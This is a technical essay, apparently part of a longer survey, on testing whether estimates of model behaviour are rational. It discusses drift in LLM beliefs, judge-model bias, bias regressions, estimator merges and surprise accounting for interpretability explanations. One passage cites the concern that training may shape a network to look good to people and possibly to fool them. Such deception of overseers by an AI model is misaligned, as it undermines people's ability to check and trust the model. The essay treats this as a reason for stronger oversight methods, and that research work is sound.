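Researchers don't need judge models if they can read a model's probabilities directly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a model to answer each multiple-choice question many times in a row, and computed the exact probability it gave every option at each step. The model's earlier answers stay in its prompt but contain no new facts about the question, so its probabilities should not change on average.

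When Llama 3.1 8B answered a common-sense question, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues measured this drift for Llama and OLMo 3 7B on 50 questions from three benchmarks. They used the distance between the model's next prediction and its average prediction several answers later. This distance has no sign, so it does not distinguish overreaction from underreaction. It is also above zero for a perfectly coherent model when the later average comes from a limited number of simulated sequences, so comparing methods is more informative than looking at the distance alone.

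The drift shrank when the prompt included a few answers that the model had given separately, in the ordinary way. Training the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones also reduced the drift, and combining the two changes worked best.

Less drift sometimes came with worse calibration. On the CommonsenseQA benchmark, increasing the number of these starting answers from one to five made Llama's beliefs more stable and raised its accuracy from 74% to 78%. But its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right, also rose, from 0.152 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for rational beliefs but does not guarantee calibration.

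A model's beliefs can also settle on wrong answers. When Llama gave long sequences of answers with no starting answers provided, its accuracy on this benchmark was 50%, compared with 78% when it answered each question once. Asking for repeated answers evidently changed how the model responded, so the unusual task may have caused part of the drift.

### Why the direction differs

The studies disagree about the direction in which revisions are predictable.

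| Study | What the model gets between estimates | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | More reasoning, no new data | Beliefs move further the way they lean |
| Akke and colleagues | Results of new experiments | Overreaction |
| *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* | The next value of a series | Overreaction |
| Kim and colleagues | Its own earlier answers | Early drift, no direction measured |
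| Falck and colleagues | Its own simulated data | Drift on longer continuations |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare, because both studies regress the change in belief on the previous belief. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they have rich prior knowledge and no new data, and overreact when weak data arrive. This explanation fits the table, but the two studies also used different models, tasks and ways of measuring beliefs.

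Random noise in the judge's answers cannot explain the positive scores, because independent noise pushes this slope below zero. He et al. did not correct for this noise, which more likely made their positive scores too low than too high. Noise could explain the slightly negative average in forecasting debates, which is closer to zero than the slope that noise alone produced in Akke et al.'s simulation.

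The way He and colleagues used their judge could bias the scores upwards. GPT-4o received all the steps of a piece of reasoning at once and filled in a probability for each. The instructions told it to consider only the current and earlier steps, but the later ones were in view. Suppose a share λ of each coming revision leaks into the belief recorded before it. If the true beliefs are rational, with variance V, and their revisions have variance R, the slope becomes

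λ(1 − λ)R / (V + λ²R).

If R is a quarter of V, a 20% leak gives a slope of 0.04, which would match the forecasting average. With revisions of this size, no amount of leakage gives a slope above about 0.06, so explaining the average of 0.10 for contested opinions would require larger revisions or real entrenchment. Showing the judge one step at a time would prevent the leakage.

The judge was also instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the recorded belief is GPT-4o's view of the question after reading the reasoning, which may differ from that of the model that wrote it. If a one-sided argument gradually persuades the judge, the score will be positive even if the writing model's confidence never changed.

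He and colleagues consider judge bias highly unlikely because other judges agreed with GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other language models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators, who rated only about 20 questions each. These correlations compare levels of belief, and judges can agree on which questions have likely answers while making the same mistake about how beliefs change. The human evaluators also did the task the same way as the judge models, so their agreement is weak evidence against a flaw in the task itself.

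Akke and colleagues' judge read one round at a time, so later results could not affect its estimates of earlier beliefs. Their noise correction could still miss errors that carry over between rounds. If half of each error carries over, and the errors have a fifth of the variance of the true beliefs, a rational agent would have a corrected slope of about −0.045. Judging the same text repeatedly would not reveal errors that the text causes every time. A judge that exaggerates all beliefs by the same factor is less of a concern, because changes in rational beliefs are still unpredictable when exaggerated.

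Kim and colleagues used exact probabilities, so a judge could not have caused the drift in their experiments. Language models' revisions can therefore be predictable without any measurement error, but the evidence that they tend in a particular direction is weaker.

### Repeating the tests on explanations of activations

None of the slopes above applies to an estimator that analyses a network from outside, so the tests would have to be rerun on that estimator's own estimates. For Wu and colleagues' cumulant propagation, the tests would involve no judge.

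Researchers would also have to compare the slope of the revisions with accuracy again. They could vary the width and depth of random networks instead of models and prompts. For each combination, they would calculate the slope from the estimates alone and measure the mean squared error against a sampled truth, scaled by the variance of the network's output as before. If larger slopes went with larger errors, they would then fit that relationship on some network sizes and check whether it predicts the errors on others. Without this check, there is little reason to trust the slope as a substitute for true values on networks too large to sample.

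A rational reference would help catch mistakes in the test, as it did for Falck and colleagues and for Akke and colleagues. On small networks, a researcher could use a very large sample to regress the true averages on all the estimates available at each rung, then treat the fitted values as a new ladder. This ladder should pass the test on fresh networks from the same distribution, apart from small fitting errors, so a larger failure would mean that the test is at fault.

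Verbal explanations would still need a language model to turn words into predicted activations, so some of the judge's problems would recur. Each prompt should contain only the statements up to that rung, so that later statements can't influence earlier predictions. Probes that forecast a model's output would need a new estimate at each token, one that can go down as well as up, instead of a running maximum.

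## What a pass or a rejection shows about an explanation

A rejection means that some correction would make the estimates more accurate over the population tested. The explanation may still be good, and a poor explanation may pass. Christiano and colleagues eventually decided against using their own accuracy conditions to define good estimation.

### The case against requiring a pass

Combining arguments exactly can take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues show this for the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. That average equals a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables,

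E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃,

where C₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, and so on. Mathematicians call this sum the hafnian of the table of covariances. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings, and forty have about 3 × 10²³. A heuristic argument can add up some of the pairings and ignore the rest. If the covariances are independent standard normal draws, every such partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate.

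Suppose an estimator receives two partial sums, each covering *a* pairings, with *c* of them in common. The regression merge gives each sum the weight *a*/(*a* + *c*), which is 1 if they share nothing and ½ if they are identical, so the estimator has to count the shared pairings. A short formula can cover exponentially many pairings, and Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the overlap between two such formulas is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, a task with no known fast method. They conjecture that no other fast way of merging the sums would be accurate either.

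The estimator can often do an approximate merge by drawing random pairings from one sum and checking how many also belong to the other. This becomes slow when the two sums are nearly identical, for example when they cover huge sets that differ by a single pairing. Penalizing large weights would probably avoid the slowdown, but Christiano and colleagues expect that the merged estimate would then not always be self-accurate.

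Their work on permanents raises a different problem. Besides the row estimate R and the column estimate K, they consider a cruder matrix estimate, M. For a table with n rows and n columns, M is n! times the nth power of the average entry. If the entries of a 3 × 3 table are independent standard normal draws, the regression merge of all three is approximately

0.872(R + K) − 0.298M.

For a table with 1 in one corner and 0.01 everywhere else, the permanent is about 0.0002, but the merge gives −0.0027. The permanent here is a sum of products of positive numbers, so it is easy to prove that a negative value is impossible.

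For tables without negative entries, Christiano and colleagues describe a more natural merge, RK/M. It starts from M, multiplies by R/M to allow for the rule that the entries in each product come from different rows, and multiplies by K/M to do the same for columns. For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the results are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Row estimate, R | (2 × 1)/2 | 1 |
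| Column estimate, K | (2 × 1)/2 | 1 |
| Matrix estimate, M | 2 × (3/4)² | 1.125 |
| Merged estimate, RK/M | 1 × 1/1.125 | 0.889 |
| Permanent | 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 | 1 |

The merged estimate is sensible. It is never negative for such tables, and it is zero whenever a row or column contains only zeros, except that it is undefined when the whole table is zero. But it is neither 1-accurate nor self-accurate. One can check this on all sixteen 2 × 2 tables of zeros and ones, counting the merge as 0 for the table of zeros.

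| Estimate | Average error | Bias regression | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | Intercept 0, slope 1 | 0.063 |
| RK/M | 0.090 | Intercept 0.065, slope 1.061 | 0.034 |
| Regression on R, K, M and a constant | 0 | Intercept 0, slope 1 | 0.015 |

The row estimate passes the bias regression and RK/M fails it, even though the row estimate's mean squared error is nearly twice as large. The full regression is the most accurate of the three, but it gives 0.29 for the table of zeros. Correcting RK/M with its own regression line would lower its mean squared error to 0.025. However, the correction would also raise the estimate to 0.065 for the nine tables with an empty row or column, where RK/M's estimate of 0 is exactly right.

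Christiano and colleagues consider the choice of distribution perhaps the greatest limitation of accuracy. For example, the errors of R on 2 × 2 tables average zero when the entries are independent and normally distributed, but they are always positive when the larger entry of each row lies on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The same estimate therefore passes the test on the first population and fails it on the second, and you can't tell from a single table which population it belongs to.

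### A diagnostic need not be a definition

These objections count against defining good estimation as accuracy. A diagnostic only needs to find errors worth investigating, which is easier. Christiano and colleagues still endorse the principle of unpredictable errors, though they have no formal version they find satisfactory.

The reply partly answers the objection about computation, because a tester needs only averages over a sample of cases, not the exact weights for merging two arguments. But those averages can also be hard to estimate. With 20 variables, each pairing contributes a product of ten covariances. The square of that product has an average of 1 and a variance of 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 6 million cases. With 40 variables, it takes about 350 billion.

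If the conjecture about merging is right, there are also problems where every fast estimator would fail a large enough test. A rejection alone would then say nothing about which estimator to prefer, and the tester would need to know the size of the fault. Christiano and colleagues' definition of approximate accuracy provides a scale. It compares the best correction, c*X, with the estimate f itself:

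√E[(c*X)²] ≤ ε · √E[f²].

For RK/M on the sixteen tables, the best constant correction is 13% of the typical size of the estimate, and the best rescaling is 12%. The merge would pass with ε = 0.2 and fail with ε = 0.1. The tester should choose ε before seeing the results, based on how much error is acceptable for the intended use.

Testers need a separate check for estimates that contradict known facts. They can require estimates to stay within provable limits and reject any correction that breaks those limits, even if the correction lowers the mean squared error.

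The objection about distributions is harder to answer. If someone plans to use an estimator on a particular class of networks, that class is a natural population, and the test result applies to it. The Alignment Research Center's later matching sampling principle likewise averages errors over random contexts. But for an explanation of one behaviour in one trained network, the tester has to invent a population of similar targets, and another reasonable choice might reverse the result. Repeating the test on several populations would at least show whether the result depends on the choice.

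### Other causes of a rejection

An estimator may be aiming at something other than the average. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied forecasters for whom errors in one direction cost more. Suppose a target is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a squared underestimate costs three times as much as a squared overestimate. The best estimate is then 0.75, although the average is 0.5. In general, if underestimates receive a share α of the total weight, rational errors satisfy

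E[eX] = (1 − 2α) · E[|e|X]

for any predictor X in the information set. Here α is ¾ and the average absolute error is ½, so the average error should be −¼, as it is.

Elliott and colleagues tested 108 professional forecasters of American output growth, 90 of whom had underpredicted it on average. The bias regression rejected rationality for 29 at the 5% level. Once the tests allowed overprediction and underprediction to carry different losses, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce. Only a modest asymmetry was needed, though the tests probably had little power because there were few forecasts per person. Unequal losses can also hide a fault by cancelling the effect of information that the forecaster used badly.

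The formula suggests regressing the absolute errors on the same predictors as a check. If a predictor, measured from its own average, is unrelated to the size of the errors, unequal penalties of this kind cannot explain why it predicts their direction. This excuse hardly applies to cumulant propagation, which explicitly estimates an average.

A language model that predicts activations might report a median or a most likely value instead of a mean, and either can look biased when tested as a mean. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) gives a test for each of the three. The median test replaces the error with +1 when the truth is below the estimate and −1 when it is above. For nearly 4,000 survey forecasts of people's own incomes, the tests rejected rationality when the forecasts were treated as means or medians, but not when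 they were treated as most likely values. The Federal Reserve's growth forecasts passed only as means. Predictions pass more easily if they can be interpreted as any of these quantities, so the tester should ask the model for a specific one in advance.

Predictable revisions may also come from rungs that are not nested. The tester can check this by merging each estimate with the earlier ones and repeating the test.

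A correction to an estimate is worth computing only if it takes less compute than getting the same improvement from random runs. Suppose an estimate is as accurate as 10,000 random runs, and a correction would remove 1% of its mean squared error. Combining the estimate with about 101 random runs, suitably weighted, would reduce the error by the same amount, so the correction should take less compute than those runs. Multiplying every estimate by 0.992, as pscamillo's results suggest for the contest networks, takes almost no compute. Tracking another order of cumulants may take much more, since Wu and colleagues' upper bound on the running time of the basic version of cumulant propagation grows by a factor of roughly the network's width with each order.

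A test can reject an estimator because of a deliberate design choice. The Alignment Research Center wants estimators to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they deduce an estimate from a network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, an argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, while sampling would give 1. If the population contains many networks that always output 1, the 100 results predict the mechanistic estimator's error almost perfectly, so the test can reject it.

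This estimator wastes information by the economists' standard. Winer gives a reason to accept this: training has optimized the network's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so its tested behaviour may be unrepresentative. On this view, one should find the structure that makes the output always 1 and supply it as an argument. Using the sampled outputs to correct the estimate would make it more accurate but would not improve the explanation.

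### Other causes of a pass

A researcher can make an estimate pass by adjusting it with a fitted straight line, without understanding the network any better. Suppose the researcher regresses the truth on an estimate G and replaces G with the fitted value, G* = a + bG. Least-squares residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with G, and therefore with G*. If b is not zero, regressing the truth on G* in the same data then gives an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1.

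Recalibration can make even an estimate unrelated to the truth pass the test. Among 100 cases, such an estimate will typically have a correlation of about 0.1 with the truth, positive or negative, by chance. After recalibration on those cases, it passes perfectly on them while explaining 1% of the variation. On new cases, the slope from regressing the truth on the recalibrated estimate should be near 0, but the estimate varies so little that detecting the difference from 1 with 80% power takes about 784 cases. Comparing its mean squared error on new cases with that of a constant estimate would also show how little it adds.

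A recalibration that works on new networks is a useful correction, but the explanation may still be wrong. For example, recalibrating the earlier explanation that ignored variance gives 0.163 + 0.922G, which passes on the five ReLU neurons. But if the standard deviation of the weighted sum doubles for the neuron with m = 0, its average activation rises from 0.399 to 0.798, while the recalibrated estimate stays at 0.163.

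Selecting arguments can also produce a pass. Suppose the target is the sum of 100 terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Someone who has computed every term reveals ten of them, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to reveal a positive or a negative one. The estimator counts each unrevealed term as 0, so each revision is +1 or −1. The revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, and the variance of the estimates rises at every step, exactly as if the ten terms had been chosen at random, so the estimates pass every test of the revisions.

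The coin tosses are unrelated to the true sum, so the slope of the bias regression is 0. With ten randomly chosen terms, it would be 1. Telling the two cases apart requires either the true values or knowledge of how the person chose the arguments. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should be responsible for detecting cherry-picked arguments.

Estimates can also pass because they say almost nothing, or because every rung shares the same error.

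### What to check next

Researchers can first check any correction on held-out networks, which played no part in building the estimator or choosing the tests. If the correction helps there, they can then investigate whether the explanation describes how the network works. They can do this by intervening on the network, for example by changing a weight or fixing an activation, and comparing the change in the target with the change that the explanation predicts.

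An intervention needs a control, because disturbing a network in almost any way may have some effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests claims that a particular direction, meaning a pattern across many activations, carries information about a cue. For each held-out item, the study puts two other directions through the same procedure. One comes from refitting the method on shuffled labels, and the other is random but matches the typical spread of the activations. Any effect these directions produce must come from the procedure, not the cue.

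*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar control for the whole method of explanation. The researcher applies the method to networks with randomized weights and scores each result in the same way. If k of B randomized networks score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

(k + 1)/(B + 1).

If none of 99 randomized networks scores as well as the trained one, the p-value is 0.01. This control suits explanations of behaviour that a network learned in training. It would be misleading for cumulant propagation, which should work on random networks.

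Surprise accounting asks a different question: how much coincidence remains after the explanation? Alignment Research Center measures this in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first part grows with the number of free choices in the explanation. The second is smaller when the explanation makes the behaviour more probable. The table applies this to the earlier circuit, which outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

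| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A list of all 256 outputs would leave no surprise but would itself take 256 bits, so it would be no better than having no explanation. An estimator with that list makes no errors, so it would pass every rationality test. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues similarly call an exhaustive check of every input a valid explanation but a bad one, because each step seems to work out by coincidence. A list can still be good enough if no explanation has a lower total of length and surprise, as may happen when a network has memorized unrelated facts.

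The same calculation can show whether a recalibration improves the fit enough to justify the numbers it adds. The total resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical measure that adds about ½ log₂ N bits for each number fitted to N cases. With 1,024 cases, fitting an intercept and a slope adds 10 bits. If the errors are normally distributed, lowering the mean squared error by 1% removes only 512 × log₂(1/0.99) = 7.4 bits, while lowering it by 2% removes 14.9 bits, enough to reduce the total.

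Counting bits is much harder for a real network than for a circuit of 15 gates. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of small trained networks, uses surprise accounting to judge full understanding, but its practical measure is mean squared error for a given amount of computation. For a network with only 432 parameters, *AlgZoo* describes matching random sampling on this measure as a potential breakthrough, and full understanding as harder still. Alignment Research Center was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for events too rare to sample.

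The following guide matches common results with the checks to make next.

| Result | What to check next |
|---|---|
| The average error or the slope is wrong | Confirm that the estimator aims at an average. Then fit a correction on some networks and try it on others. |
| A value the estimator already had predicts its errors | Compare the gain from using that value with the cost. If it is cheap to use, change how the estimator combines its arguments. |
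| Only information the estimator lacked predicts its errors | Look for the missing structure, add it as an argument, and repeat the test. |
| Revisions are predictable | Check for noise and for rungs that are not nested. Then run the bias regression at each rung on networks small enough to sample. |
| Revisions pass, but there are no true values | Find out who chose the arguments and how. Repeat with a random order, and look for shared errors on smaller networks. |
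| The bias regression passes on the data used for fitting | Repeat it on new networks before drawing any conclusion. |
| Everything passes, but the estimates hardly vary | Compare their mean squared error with that of a constant, and add more predictors to the regression. |
| Everything passes on new networks, and the errors are small | Intervene on the network with suitable controls. For learned behaviour, try the method on randomized networks. Where counting bits is feasible, compare the total surprise with that of a simple list of outputs. |
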